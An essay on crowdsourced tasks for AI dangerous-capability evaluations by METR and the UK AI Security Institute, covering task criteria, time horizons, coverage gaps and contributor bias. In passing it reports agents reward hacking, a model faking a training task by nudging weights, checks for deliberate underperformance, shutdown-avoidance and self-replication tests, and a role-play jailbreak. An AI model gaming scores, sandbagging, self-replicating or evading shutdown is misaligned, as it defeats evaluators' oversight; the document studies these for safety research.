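# Crowdsourced tasks in dangerous capability evaluations, and which risks they can detect

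## How evaluators commission tasks from outside contributors

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or has the skills needed to do it. AI developers and governments use these evaluations to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. One type, the autonomy evaluation, tests what an AI agent can do by itself over many steps, such as copying itself to a new server. The agent is a language model connected to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action to the model.

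Evaluators judge a model by combining its results on a set of tasks, called a task suite. At least two organisations have tried to buy tasks for their suites from the public: METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both offered bounties, which are publicly advertised payments for tasks that meet stated criteria. A contributor is a person outside the evaluating organisation who proposes, writes or test-runs a task.

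### One task, from instructions to result

METR's *Bounty*, the original call for tasks, includes a simple example in which the agent must build a local web application for playing an obscure, complicated variant of a well-known board game. The task's author writes the instructions, in this case the rules of the game and a list of what the application must do. The author also writes code that prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent's actions away from real systems. The code installs packages, copies in any files the agent needs and sets how much of the internet the agent can reach.

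The evaluators then start the machine and give the agent its instructions. The agent types commands, runs Python, reads the output and tries again, until it uses a "submit" action or exhausts its budget. A scoring function, which is code or a rubric, then turns the agent's work into a score, which METR wanted to be between 0 and 1. A page with a roughly working board might get a low score, and one that handles every odd rule correctly would get the highest. Odd rules rarely come up in play, so METR suggested requiring that the application be able to start from any position written in a standard form. The scorer can then load positions where those rules apply. An author can make easier versions of the task, for example by dropping the graphical interface or supplying the game logic. The versions form a task family, a group of similar tasks built on one idea, usually by one author.

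METR included some tasks that seem harmless, such as one involving a board game, because an agent that can carry out many kinds of multi-day expert projects might be dangerous in ways that no list of specific threats would anticipate. METR hoped that an agent passing most of the suite would seem quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk, and that an agent making almost no progress would seem very unlikely to. These judgments are based on results from the whole suite, so no single task has to indicate danger by itself.

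METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the remaining steps from scores to a suite result. Staff launch six independent runs of each task. Software and people check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut in the scoring function or environment to pass a task without the capability it is meant to test. Reviewers correct the scores where necessary. METR then compares the agent's results with human baselines, which are recorded attempts by skilled people that show how long a task takes. Where several people succeeded, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so attempts of four and nine hours give a task length of six hours.

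The last step is a curve. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and for each model it fits the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h and, if b is 1, a 20% chance when t is four times h.

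A single time horizon hides how much a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and gave mixed results on the rest. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks are chosen. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR attributed such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. Most of the new estimates lay within the old error bars, although those error bars are wide.

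AISI has reported some results as simple success rates. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Why look outside

METR researcher David Rein said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work, ahead of paying people to attempt them. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the time horizon paper's authors said that those attempts, which served as baselines, cost over $150,000, with more spent on the bounty. The same author said that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars. AISI reports that building its evaluation suites took thousands of hours.

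Variety is a better reason than money to commission tasks from outside contributors, since money alone would be a reason to hire more staff. If every task in a suite depends on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing can raise the whole result, and the evaluators learn little about anything else. METR therefore wanted tasks on which agents get stuck for different reasons, which a small team has trouble supplying by itself. Rein said software dominates the suite partly because METR's people are software engineers, and also because software skills are relevant to the threats METR worries about and code is easy to check automatically. METR also took in existing work. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024), METR's founder Beth Barnes described a plan to import other people's tasks and add human baselines to them. AISI also gave breadth as the purpose of its call.

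Many existing tasks are also already online with their answers, and a model that saw an answer in training can repeat it without having the skill. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks lasting more than a minute, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A new task written privately for the evaluator avoids this problem at first, and METR told contributors to keep their files private, post nothing about their tasks and turn off chat history in ChatGPT.

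Commissioning new tasks lowers the risk of memorised answers but leaves a smaller risk that is harder to detect, because each outside author also knows the answer. The HCAST contributor pointed out that METR had marked the contributed task as fully private but could not be sure whether its author had reused the ideas elsewhere, or whether someone else had then published a summary. Neither had happened, but the contributor objected to how much METR was taking on trust.

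### The two bounties

METR opened its bounty in December 2023. It invited rough ideas, detailed specifications and finished, tested tasks, and it also hoped to find people to hire. In a smaller call, METR asked for software containing extremely tricky bugs and expected to want 10 to 30 examples. METR had paid out more than $100,000 by the time the main bounty closed to submissions on 18 November 2024. At the standard rate of $300 per hour of human work in a task, $100,000 would pay for roughly 40 tasks of eight hours each, or fewer if METR paid many bonuses.

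At least one purchased task can be traced to a published result. The HCAST contributor wrote it in April 2024, and METR used it in the time horizon paper in March 2025. None of the people METR paid to produce baselines completed the task, so METR estimated how long it would take a person.

METR gave no reason for closing the bounty. *Pausing the Bounty* thanked contributors, told anyone still waiting for a decision to get in touch, and said that METR was still keen to receive ideas and to hire people to build tasks on contract, so METR evidently still needed tasks. It had named quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing open submissions, so it may have closed the bounty because checking them took too much staff time, but it has not confirmed this.

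The UK's AISI opened its call on 5 November 2024, less than two weeks before METR's closed. METR had advised AISI on the call. AISI asked for autonomy evaluations and agent scaffolds. Applicants first submitted a design. Those who passed this stage received £2,000 for computing costs and built the evaluation, with final work due by 15 March 2025.

Very little is public about the bounty's results. AISI moved the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December because of "higher-than-expected interest", but there seems to be no published count of applications or accepted tasks. On 1 July 2025, after receiving 18 tenders, the institute concluded a contract for an outside partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. It is unknown whether the bounty's results influenced that choice.

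Both calls ended before the shortage of long tasks became acute. METR's revised suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and only five of those had human baselines. Within weeks METR described the suite in its *Progress Report* (2026) as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of it. By May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of the two headline findings in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that measurement has become harder. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

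### From the call to a judgement about a model

The evaluator first issues a call for tasks, stating what it wants and what it will refuse. Some readers have the time and knowledge to respond, but most people who know about a given danger probably never see the call. The payment offered influences which ideas contributors choose and how large they make the tasks.

Evaluators then run a series of checks to decide which submitted tasks enter the suite. At METR, a contributor could first send a specification, which METR's *Specification* describes as covering the setup, the steps needed to complete the task, the likely sticking points and the scoring. A finished submission contained the task's code, documentation and a record of a trial by someone other than the author, which was meant to expose ambiguous instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts. At AISI, a member of the technical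 staff reviewed each application before anyone started building the task.

The scoring function scores the remaining tasks, and evaluators use the scores to infer what the model could do in the world. Losses at the earlier stages affect that inference through coverage, the share of the ways to cause harm for which the suite has at least one valid task. A suite with valid tasks for six out of ten ways would have 60% coverage. Nobody has an agreed list of the ways, so coverage is easier to reason about than to measure.

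### False reassurance and false alarm

In *Desiderata*, its later list of criteria, METR told contributors that a good task is one where success would be scary or failure would be comforting. But a task can give false reassurance if a model that has the dangerous capability scores low, or a false alarm if a model that lacks it scores high.

A task can falsely reassure evaluators if the model fails it for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. For instance, a model might refuse a realistic hacking task on ethical grounds, and the evaluator would learn nothing about its skill. Barnes similarly said that one proposed task did not suit the strengths of language models, so failing it would be weak evidence that a model was harmless. A developer that trusts the low score may release the model without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and if it publishes the model's weights,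 it cannot take them back.

Barnes worried about false alarms, in which a model is very good at one narrow thing and evaluators demand expensive mitigations for a system that is not concerning. Barnes also described a model that was supposed to train another model but instead altered the weights slightly to imitate training, which was enough to match the reference model's performance. If evaluators took such a score at face value, they could delay a useful release or impose costly safeguards on it, and developers could become less inclined to believe the next warning.

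The HCAST contributor thought that people who say a system is safe should bear the burden of proof, which makes false reassurance a worse mistake than a false alarm. That seems right where the possible harm is catastrophic, although a suite that flagged every model as dangerous would be useless for making decisions. False reassurance can also be harder to detect. Evaluators can investigate a suspicious success or failure by reading the record of the run, but they have no record to read if the suite has no task for a particular danger.

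METR checked for both errors when it evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model. Automated review of the model's reasoning suggested that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Neither check could make up for a task missing from the evaluation.

### What language datasets can add

Researchers have spent years studying how paid crowds shape language datasets, but few have studied how contributors shape agent tasks. The work on language data has looked for annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people write items that let a model answer without the intended skill. For example, if writers asked for a false sentence often use the word "not", a model can score well by looking for "not". Researchers have also studied adversarial data collection, which means asking contributors for items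 that a current model gets wrong, or keeping only such items. There is a related worry about METR's tasks, because METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do. In notes that METR (2026) published, one of its researchers acknowledged this as a possible source of selection bias. But the comparison is loose, because a language dataset typically holds thousands of short texts by many low-paid workers, whereas an autonomy suite holds a few hundred software environments, some of which took a skilled author days to build and test. A habit that does little damage across thousands of workers could matter more when one author supplies a whole task family, but careful review of each task could also remove its effects. Experiments on language data can therefore show that a kind of bias is possible and how it arises, but finding its size in an autonomy suite requires measurements on agent tasks.

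## What the call for tasks rules out before anyone contributes

A call for tasks narrows a suite before anyone contributes, because the evaluator has to say which tasks it can run, score and safely pay for. METR published its first criteria with its December 2023 call. By 14 March 2024 it had marked that post as out of date and linked to a longer guide with a revised list. There are good reasons for most of the criteria, and METR would waive several for a good enough task, but each makes some risks harder to test.

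### METR's criteria

In its first call, METR preferred automatic scoring but favored a robust rubric applied by a person over an unreliable program. In the later guide, METR wanted all scoring to be automatic and discouraged using a language model as the judge, since it is hard to test that a model will grade every possible answer correctly. METR suggested replacing a task to create a video game with one to create a payment processing system that passes test cases. A program can check whether a payment went through but not whether a game is fun. The same problem arises with any dangerous skill that a person has to judge, such as planning a fraud or writing convincing propaganda.

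Automatic scoring can also make a model look more capable than it is. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a skill that matters for automating AI research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. A suite of only automatically scored tasks would not have revealed that weakness.

METR also wanted tasks that an agent could complete using code, the command line or other text. When a reader of the first call asked about designing alloys or modelling chemical reactors, METR replied that such tasks were in scope if the work was fully digital and someone could check the solution without physical experiments. That condition excludes laboratory work, including troubleshooting that a model might offer to help a person get a dangerous procedure to work.

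METR preferred tasks that run on one virtual machine, which makes it hard to test whether an agent can move through a company's network, coordinate many copies of itself or train a large model. METR expected to make exceptions for some good tasks in machine learning and cybersecurity. It probably had to, because METR's *Introduction* to the guide gives two examples of what it might want to know: how many security vulnerabilities an agent can find in a network, and whether the agent can copy itself onto a new server. Testing either one requires several machines or a convincing imitation of them.

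METR preferred tasks that need no human participant, which makes persuasion and deception hard to test. In the guide, METR called human interaction and persuasion relevant to many threat models but very difficult to evaluate objectively, and said it was unlikely to accept persuasion tasks. Someone would have to play the victim in every run, and people respond differently. Replacing the person with a program did not satisfy METR either. The first call lists as a bad example a cybercrime task in which a simulated victim is supposed to respond in particular ways.

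METR was more open to games. One reader proposed a word-matching game against other players, then variants involving alliances and deception. METR liked the idea and suggested starting with AI opponents, then comparing the agent with people who had played against the same opponents. It warned that scores could depend heavily on what the agent assumed about its opponents. A good score would also be weak evidence about persuasion, because a model that can fool a program may not fool a wary person.

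METR required, without exception, that the agent do nothing dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. It also wanted online services to run inside the virtual machine where possible, so that a task would not change when a website did. The safety rule is reasonable, but together these choices remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. For example, METR listed bot detection among the reasons an agent might fail a task unexpectedly, but bot detection is part of what makes it hard for an agent to open accounts under false names.

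Finally, METR wanted tasks to look innocent so that well-behaved models would not refuse them. Instead of asking an agent to retrain a model that refuses illegal requests, a task could ask it to retrain one that refuses to discuss mathematics. This substitution works well because the retraining skill is nearly the same, but others are less exact. In the first call, METR said that many cybercrime activities were not great candidates, and suggested having the agent defend against an attack or identify examples of attacks. This could give a lower bound on related abilities, but an agent that recognises an attack may be unable to carry one out. METR acknowledged the trade-off and would accept a task that triggers refusals if there was no good alternative.

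METR also left out what models are inclined to do. It wanted to know whether a model could avoid shutdown when instructed to, but not whether the model would try without being asked. A perfect score on the suite would therefore be little evidence of whether a model would misbehave unprompted.

### Three substitutions

The guide pairs unsuitable tasks with better ones, and three of the pairs show what the criteria cost in practice.

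METR's first example of an unsuitable task asks the agent to persuade a person playing a cybercrime victim to send Bitcoin. METR proposed that the agent instead set up a phishing website that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange. The new task tests whether the agent can build a web page and copy a design, but not whether it can gain someone's trust, answer their doubts and keep a lie consistent through a conversation. A phishing page steals nothing until a victim visits it, so two models could build equally good pages and differ greatly in how much money they could steal. A manipulative model that codes badly would fail the task, which would be falsely reassuring.

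In another pair, monitoring a large company's network for a cyberattack becomes reading the network's logs to work out when and how an attack happened. The new task still tests whether an agent can reconstruct events from a large, messy record, but not whether it can notice an attack in time or decide when to act on incomplete information. The new instructions also reveal that there was an attack, which a live monitor would have to work out for itself. A monitor that raised false alarms every hour would be of little use, but the new task doesn't penalize an agent for seeing attacks everywhere.

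The third pair replaces exploiting a vulnerability in a live website with finding and fixing one in a website on the agent's own machine. The agent still has to find a flaw, but it no longer has to turn the flaw into a working attack, avoid detection or use the access it gains. Repair and attack can also differ greatly in difficulty, since a programmer might fix in one line a flaw that takes days to exploit. The result could therefore cause a false alarm about hacking if the agent succeeds, or false reassurance if it fails.

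All three replacements keep the technical work but remove the opponent, whether a suspicious victim, an intruder who is still active, or a defender watching the site. They measure skills an attacker needs, but not how well the agent uses them against someone who reacts.

### The limit on length

In its first call, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, wanted some that would take more than 20, and said that longer was generally better. In its later guide, METR put the ideal at six to eight hours, discouraged tasks over about ten, and set an absolute limit of about 40. It gave no reason for the ten-hour figure, but it wanted authors to split long tasks because they can hide an agent's progress. An agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts may get stuck early and fail the whole task, then appear to improve suddenly once it learns the missing step.

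Splitting a long task into separate ones also loses information. Suppose an agent completes each of ten steps 90% of the time. It scores 90% if the steps are separate tasks, but if it must complete all ten in a row without going back, and its failures are independent, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. With separate tasks, the agent also doesn't have to notice and repair its own earlier mistakes.

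By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. The suite behind its first time horizon estimates had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and its revised suite still had only 31. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

In June, a month after its warning about measurements above 16 hours, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one through testing alone. Drawing partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

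Information from the developer then became more important. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days of access and ran a few of its own tests to complement this evidence. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one machine learning task and what Anthropic had told it. A shortage of hard tasks therefore also threatens an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator has to rely more on the company whose model it is judging.

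The ten-hour limit probably explains only a small part of the shortage. If METR had collected 40-hour tasks, it might have measured time horizons four times as long, which is two doublings. On the January 2026 suite, METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the longer tasks would have helped in 2026 by keeping the suite useful for another six to nine months, until the best models caught up.

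Cost was a more serious obstacle. At METR's standard rate, a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, so $100,000 would buy only eight. Someone other than the author must also try each task, and METR needs skilled people to measure how long it takes. The people METR hired for this failed any task they had not finished within eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the time horizon paper. A 20-hour task would therefore have entered the suite without a measured length, as most of METR's long tasks did.

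The limit also applied only to outside contributors. METR's own staff could have written longer tasks at any time, including the 14 months between the end of the bounty and the revised suite. Long tasks were expensive to make, check and time whether staff or contributors wrote them, and that expense may be why METR lowered its limit.

### The UK institute's criteria

AISI evaluates models for risks in offensive cyber, dual-use chemistry and biology, and societal impacts, but it opened its bounty only to evaluations of autonomous systems and to agent scaffolds. The call's only example of a capability AISI wanted to test was an AI system's ability to replicate itself across the internet.

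AISI's technical rules, set out by Black, Arbeid and colleagues in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, required fully automated scoring. METR was more flexible, at least in its written instructions for specifications, which asked how long any manual scoring would take and whether a person had to simulate part of the task. AISI's rule fits poorly with its own aims, since *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* includes the ability to persuade or deceive humans in its scope. Few tests of that ability would qualify for a bounty that forbids human grading.

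AISI also banned tasks that encouraged an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, and recommended simulations or smaller subtasks instead. Unlike METR, it did not ask for tasks to look innocent. Black and colleagues recommended pass or fail as the main score, whereas METR preferred partial credit. They also wanted each evaluation to measure one capability, which makes a failure easier to interpret but favours tests of separate skills over tests of whether an agent can combine them. For long evaluations, they therefore recommended one end-to-end task alongside the subtasks.

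AISI set no limit on task length. It wanted some confidence that models would not saturate an evaluation within 12 to 24 months, which implies very long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before AISI's final deadline in March 2025, has a time horizon of about one hour on METR's revised suite. If horizons double every 131 days, the best models would have a 50% chance of completing a seven-hour task after one year and a 48-hour task after two. A task that followed METR's ten-hour guideline would have met only the 12-month end of AISI's target. This calculation assumes AISI's tasks resemble METR's, and a task can also be hard for reasons other than length.

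AISI's test suite for self-replication, RepliBench, is an example of its criteria in practice. In some of the tasks, an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the copies must be able to do the same. AISI tests the components of self-replication separately and uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. If a model cannot perform a necessary component, it probably cannot replicate by that route. But a model that passes every component might still fail to combine them, or a real cloud provider might detect fraud and close its account.

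### Tasks that evaluators cannot request in public

Some tasks would be dangerous even to request from strangers. METR wanted each finished task to come with a step-by-step guide to completing it, a record of a successful attempt and at least five examples of possible results. These materials are harmless for a board game, but for a task about making a pathogen more dangerous, they could amount to a tested recipe written by someone the evaluator has never vetted. A task about attacking software with an unpatched flaw could contain a working exploit. A detailed call is risky even if nobody responds, because it shows readers which steps the evaluator believes an attacker must complete to succeed.

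AISI's public documents support part of this reasoning. AISI lists cyber and chemical-biological risks among its priorities and says it cannot publish all of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive. It did not say why it left those fields out of the bounty, so sensitivity may not have been the only reason.

Evaluators can safely request cyber tasks that use public information. One commenter on METR's call proposed giving the agent the published description of a known vulnerability and asking it to write an attack for Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit. Posting the idea did little harm because the flaw was already public. But the tasks that are safest to request are often the least informative, because a model may have seen an attack on a known flaw in its training data, and success would then reveal little about whether it could attack a new one.

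### How examples influence contributors

A call can also narrow the suite unintentionally, through its examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect, which it calls instruction bias, in 14 datasets that test language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions that gave about eight examples on average. The study identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the finished dataset.

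On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared the dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the items workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instructions. Those five had relatively many examples, so adding more examples does not necessarily solve the problem.

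These figures alone do not prove that workers copied the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. For one dataset, 68% of the questions used "how long" when the students saw examples, compared with 38% when they did not. For the other, 32% of the questions asked for the name of someone or something with examples, compared with 8% without. The experiment was very small and did not use ordinary crowdworkers, but the large differences suggest that examples influence what people write.

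To measure how the bias affects models, the researchers also trained models only on items with the dominant pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. Smaller models averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, while larger models averaged 54.5 and 50. The smaller models' drop was larger in part because their average included an arithmetic dataset that the larger models' average did not. Without that dataset, the smaller models' scores fell by about 16%, compared with 8% for the larger ones. After training on all the items, the gaps shrank to 7% and 3%, so a dataset dominated by one pattern can still overstate a model's skill, though usually by much less.

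The study seems to have had little follow-up. *Blind Spots and Biases* (2024), a paper on the cognitive biases of people who label or write data, cites it, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with agent tasks. The study's models were also far weaker than current ones, and an agent that can build software is unlikely to fail because a contributor worded the instructions differently. The more plausible problem for an autonomy suite is that contributors copy the ideas in the call's examples. If those are mostly web applications, hacking puzzles and machine learning projects, contributors may send more of the same, which would narrow the suite's coverage even if every task is sound.

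METR's call could have had this effect. It described a board game application and a local research task in detail, linked to a list of ideas and invited people to build any of them, so some resemblance would have been intentional. The public comments are some evidence against this effect, since readers also proposed chemical engineering, a simulated robot and games of deception. But people may comment because their ideas do not fit the examples, so these proposals are weak evidence of what most contributors submitted. Comparing accepted tasks with the examples in the call would be a better test. To limit the effect, an evaluator could show each contributor a different random sample of examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend.

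### METR's case for testing general skills

METR had a reply to the complaint that its tasks leave out many threats. Its reason for including harmless tasks suggests that it doubted evaluators could rule out danger by ruling out specific threat scenarios one at a time, because someone, or the agent itself, would eventually think of another way for an agent to cause a catastrophe.

METR therefore proposed measuring the skills that many threats have in common, such as doing research, correcting errors, learning from experience and working out how unfamiliar systems behave. It preferred natural tasks to tasks built to fit a threat. Much of the difficulty in natural tasks comes from ordinary problems like broken software and unhelpful search results. In the first call, for example, METR preferred a data analysis someone was already working on to a scenario where the agent must blackmail someone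 to escape. Natural tasks are also easier to score, and models are less likely to refuse them. On this view, a harmless task can replace a dangerous one with little loss if both require the same underlying skills.

The argument is strongest when a model does badly on the tasks. An agent that cannot install a program, recover from an error or keep track of its work over several hours is unlikely to copy itself across the internet and survive there. Evaluators do not need to know which plan it would follow, because every plan requires those skills. This was a reasonable basis for reassurance in 2023, when METR wanted tasks much harder than the models it tested could complete.

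A low score on a software suite gives little reassurance about harms that do not require the skills it tests. A model might manipulate people effectively without being able to debug software, and a criminal who already has technical skills may need the model only to talk to victims. Someone with a laboratory could use a model's advice without asking it to work alone for hours.

Training can also weaken the link between the score and general ability. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that AI companies deliberately train models on cybersecurity and machine learning tasks like those in the suite, and predicts that METR's results will not generalise for that reason. Even if companies are not trying to raise their scores, a model could improve much more on these tasks than on other work, so a high score could be a false alarm about threats that depend on other skills.

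METR's argument is also less useful once models pass most of the suite. Evaluators can then no longer rule out danger on the grounds that a model lacks basic skills, but a high score does not show which harms the model could cause or which safeguards would prevent them. To find out, evaluators need tests of particular threats, including persuasion and attacks on defended systems, which METR's call discouraged or replaced with something safer.

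## Who contributes and what they know

Even a call for tasks that is open to everyone would only produce tasks from people who saw it, had an idea for a task and could build it. People write about what they know, so a narrow pool of contributors limits what a suite covers. For example, a suite written by programmers is unlikely to include a method of fraud familiar mainly to bank investigators. Tasks by the same author also tend to resemble each other, so ten tasks from one person usually reveal less about a model than ten tasks from ten people.

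### Who saw METR's call

METR posted its call on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, on the related Alignment Forum, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. It later moved the details to its own site. The smaller call for difficult bugs also appeared on the EA Forum. METR offered a 10% chance of $200 to anyone who referred a successful contributor. This could bring in people who read none of these sites, although people often refer acquaintances with similar backgrounds.

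These were sensible places to look for people who could program and had thought about AI catastrophes, but not for fraud investigators or people who run hospitals' computer networks.

Contributors also needed technical skills that had little to do with the quality of their ideas. To test a task, an author had to use Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. One reader who knew Python but not Docker prepared a mock submission, could not work out how to check it, and asked for a video call. METR replied that it probably did not have time to explain the setup and suggested finding someone else to help. Experts who could not program could still send rough ideas, but a programmer had to turn each one into a task.

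AI may be making it easier for people who can't code to contribute tasks. Ivan Bercovich has written and reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, a suite of openly contributed tasks that agents complete through a command line. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) expects difficult tasks to come from people who have AI write their code, particularly in fields such as finance, where the person with the problem is often not a developer. But Bercovich also says that the most common flaw in submissions is instructions written by AI.

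### How authors leave their mark

The clearest measurements of how much an author's habits matter come from language data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which they knew who wrote each item. OpenBookQA contains science questions, CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without a label identifying each item's author.

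| Dataset | Items | Authors | Share written by the five most prolific | Accuracy without author label | Accuracy with author label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Including the author's identity in the input improved accuracy on all three datasets, even though it should be irrelevant to the answer. The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance. BERT could also often recognise prolific authors from their writing. For the five most prolific authors in CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means perfect recognition.

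The researchers then removed five minor authors' items from the training data, tested BERT on those items, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different groups of authors. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some authors write harder questions. They took the most prolific authors one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each author's items into the training data. Accuracy on that author's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few more examples should not have helped that much if the questions were inherently hard. MNLI scores barely changed, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and depends less on a few people.

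These results do not apply directly to METR's suite, because METR does not train models on its tasks before testing them. But if a developer trains a model on an author's public tasks, the model might do unusually well on that author's private tasks.

Authors also return to subjects they like. Bercovich wrote one task about installing Windows XP in an emulator and another about installing Windows 3.11. The official Terminal-Bench dataset includes the second but not the first, which took too long to run. If it had included both, an agent that got better at installing old operating systems might have passed two tasks instead of one. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, but this does not correct for habits that an author repeats across families.

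### When a few people do most of the work

A few contributors can write most of a dataset even when hundreds take part. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave badly). Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs. About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

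Some workers saved time by reusing a template, such as a request for an insult that starts with a given letter and targets a given group. By changing the letter and the group, they could produce many attacks with little thought. Even so, the main comparisons between models did not change significantly when the researchers adjusted for prolific workers and for differences in workers' skill.

But statistical adjustment cannot add attacks that nobody wrote. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful programs. Their staff had informally discovered that a model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' dataset contained no successful attacks of that type. The researchers also doubted whether some workers could judge whether their attacks had succeeded. A worker might ask for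 bomb-making instructions and receive a confident answer without knowing whether the bomb would work.

An autonomy suite could likewise rank models correctly while missing a danger that none of its authors understands, and the stable ranking could make evaluators too confident in the suite.

Terminal-Bench appears to have drawn on a fairly large group. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) thanked 100 contributors on GitHub and a community of 1,000 on the chat service Discord. Terminal-Bench lists more than 80 contributors to version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. The list does not show how many tasks each person wrote, and some may have reviewed tasks or worked on the software.

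Active contributors can also influence what others write. Bercovich knew very little about benchmarks at first and became an official reviewer. When the project began collecting tasks for version 3, reviewers rejected the first several proposals, but once a good one arrived, many more followed. The first success may have shown people that they could meet the standard. It may also have given them something to copy, as crowdworkers copied the examples in their instructions.

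### Contributors' backgrounds

People from different backgrounds can also judge the same item differently. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to reassess 600 items from two datasets, one about socially acceptable behaviour and one about hate speech. They then correlated each group's average judgments with the original labels, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

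The labels best matched the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. On the social acceptability dataset, the correlation between labels and judgments was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries and 0.54 for people from a group of African and Islamic countries. On the hate speech dataset, it was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else.

Statistical noise may explain part of the gap, because averages from small groups are less stable, which lowers the correlation. On social acceptability, Santy and colleagues had 8,289 judgments from English-speaking countries but only 316 from the African and Islamic group. Yet people from Baltic countries had a correlation of 0.73 with 140 judgments, so group size is probably not the whole explanation.

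A task author's cultural background matters more in choosing which tasks to write than in scoring done by a program. Authors are more likely to think of scams that are common in their own country, but their nationality doesn't affect whether an agent has copied itself to a server.

Recent studies suggest that the pools remain narrow, or at least poorly documented. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 benchmark papers that used human annotators. Seventeen gave no demographic information, and none of the 29 reported age, gender or ethnicity. Thirteen of the benchmark papers had a co-author from the Allen Institute for AI.

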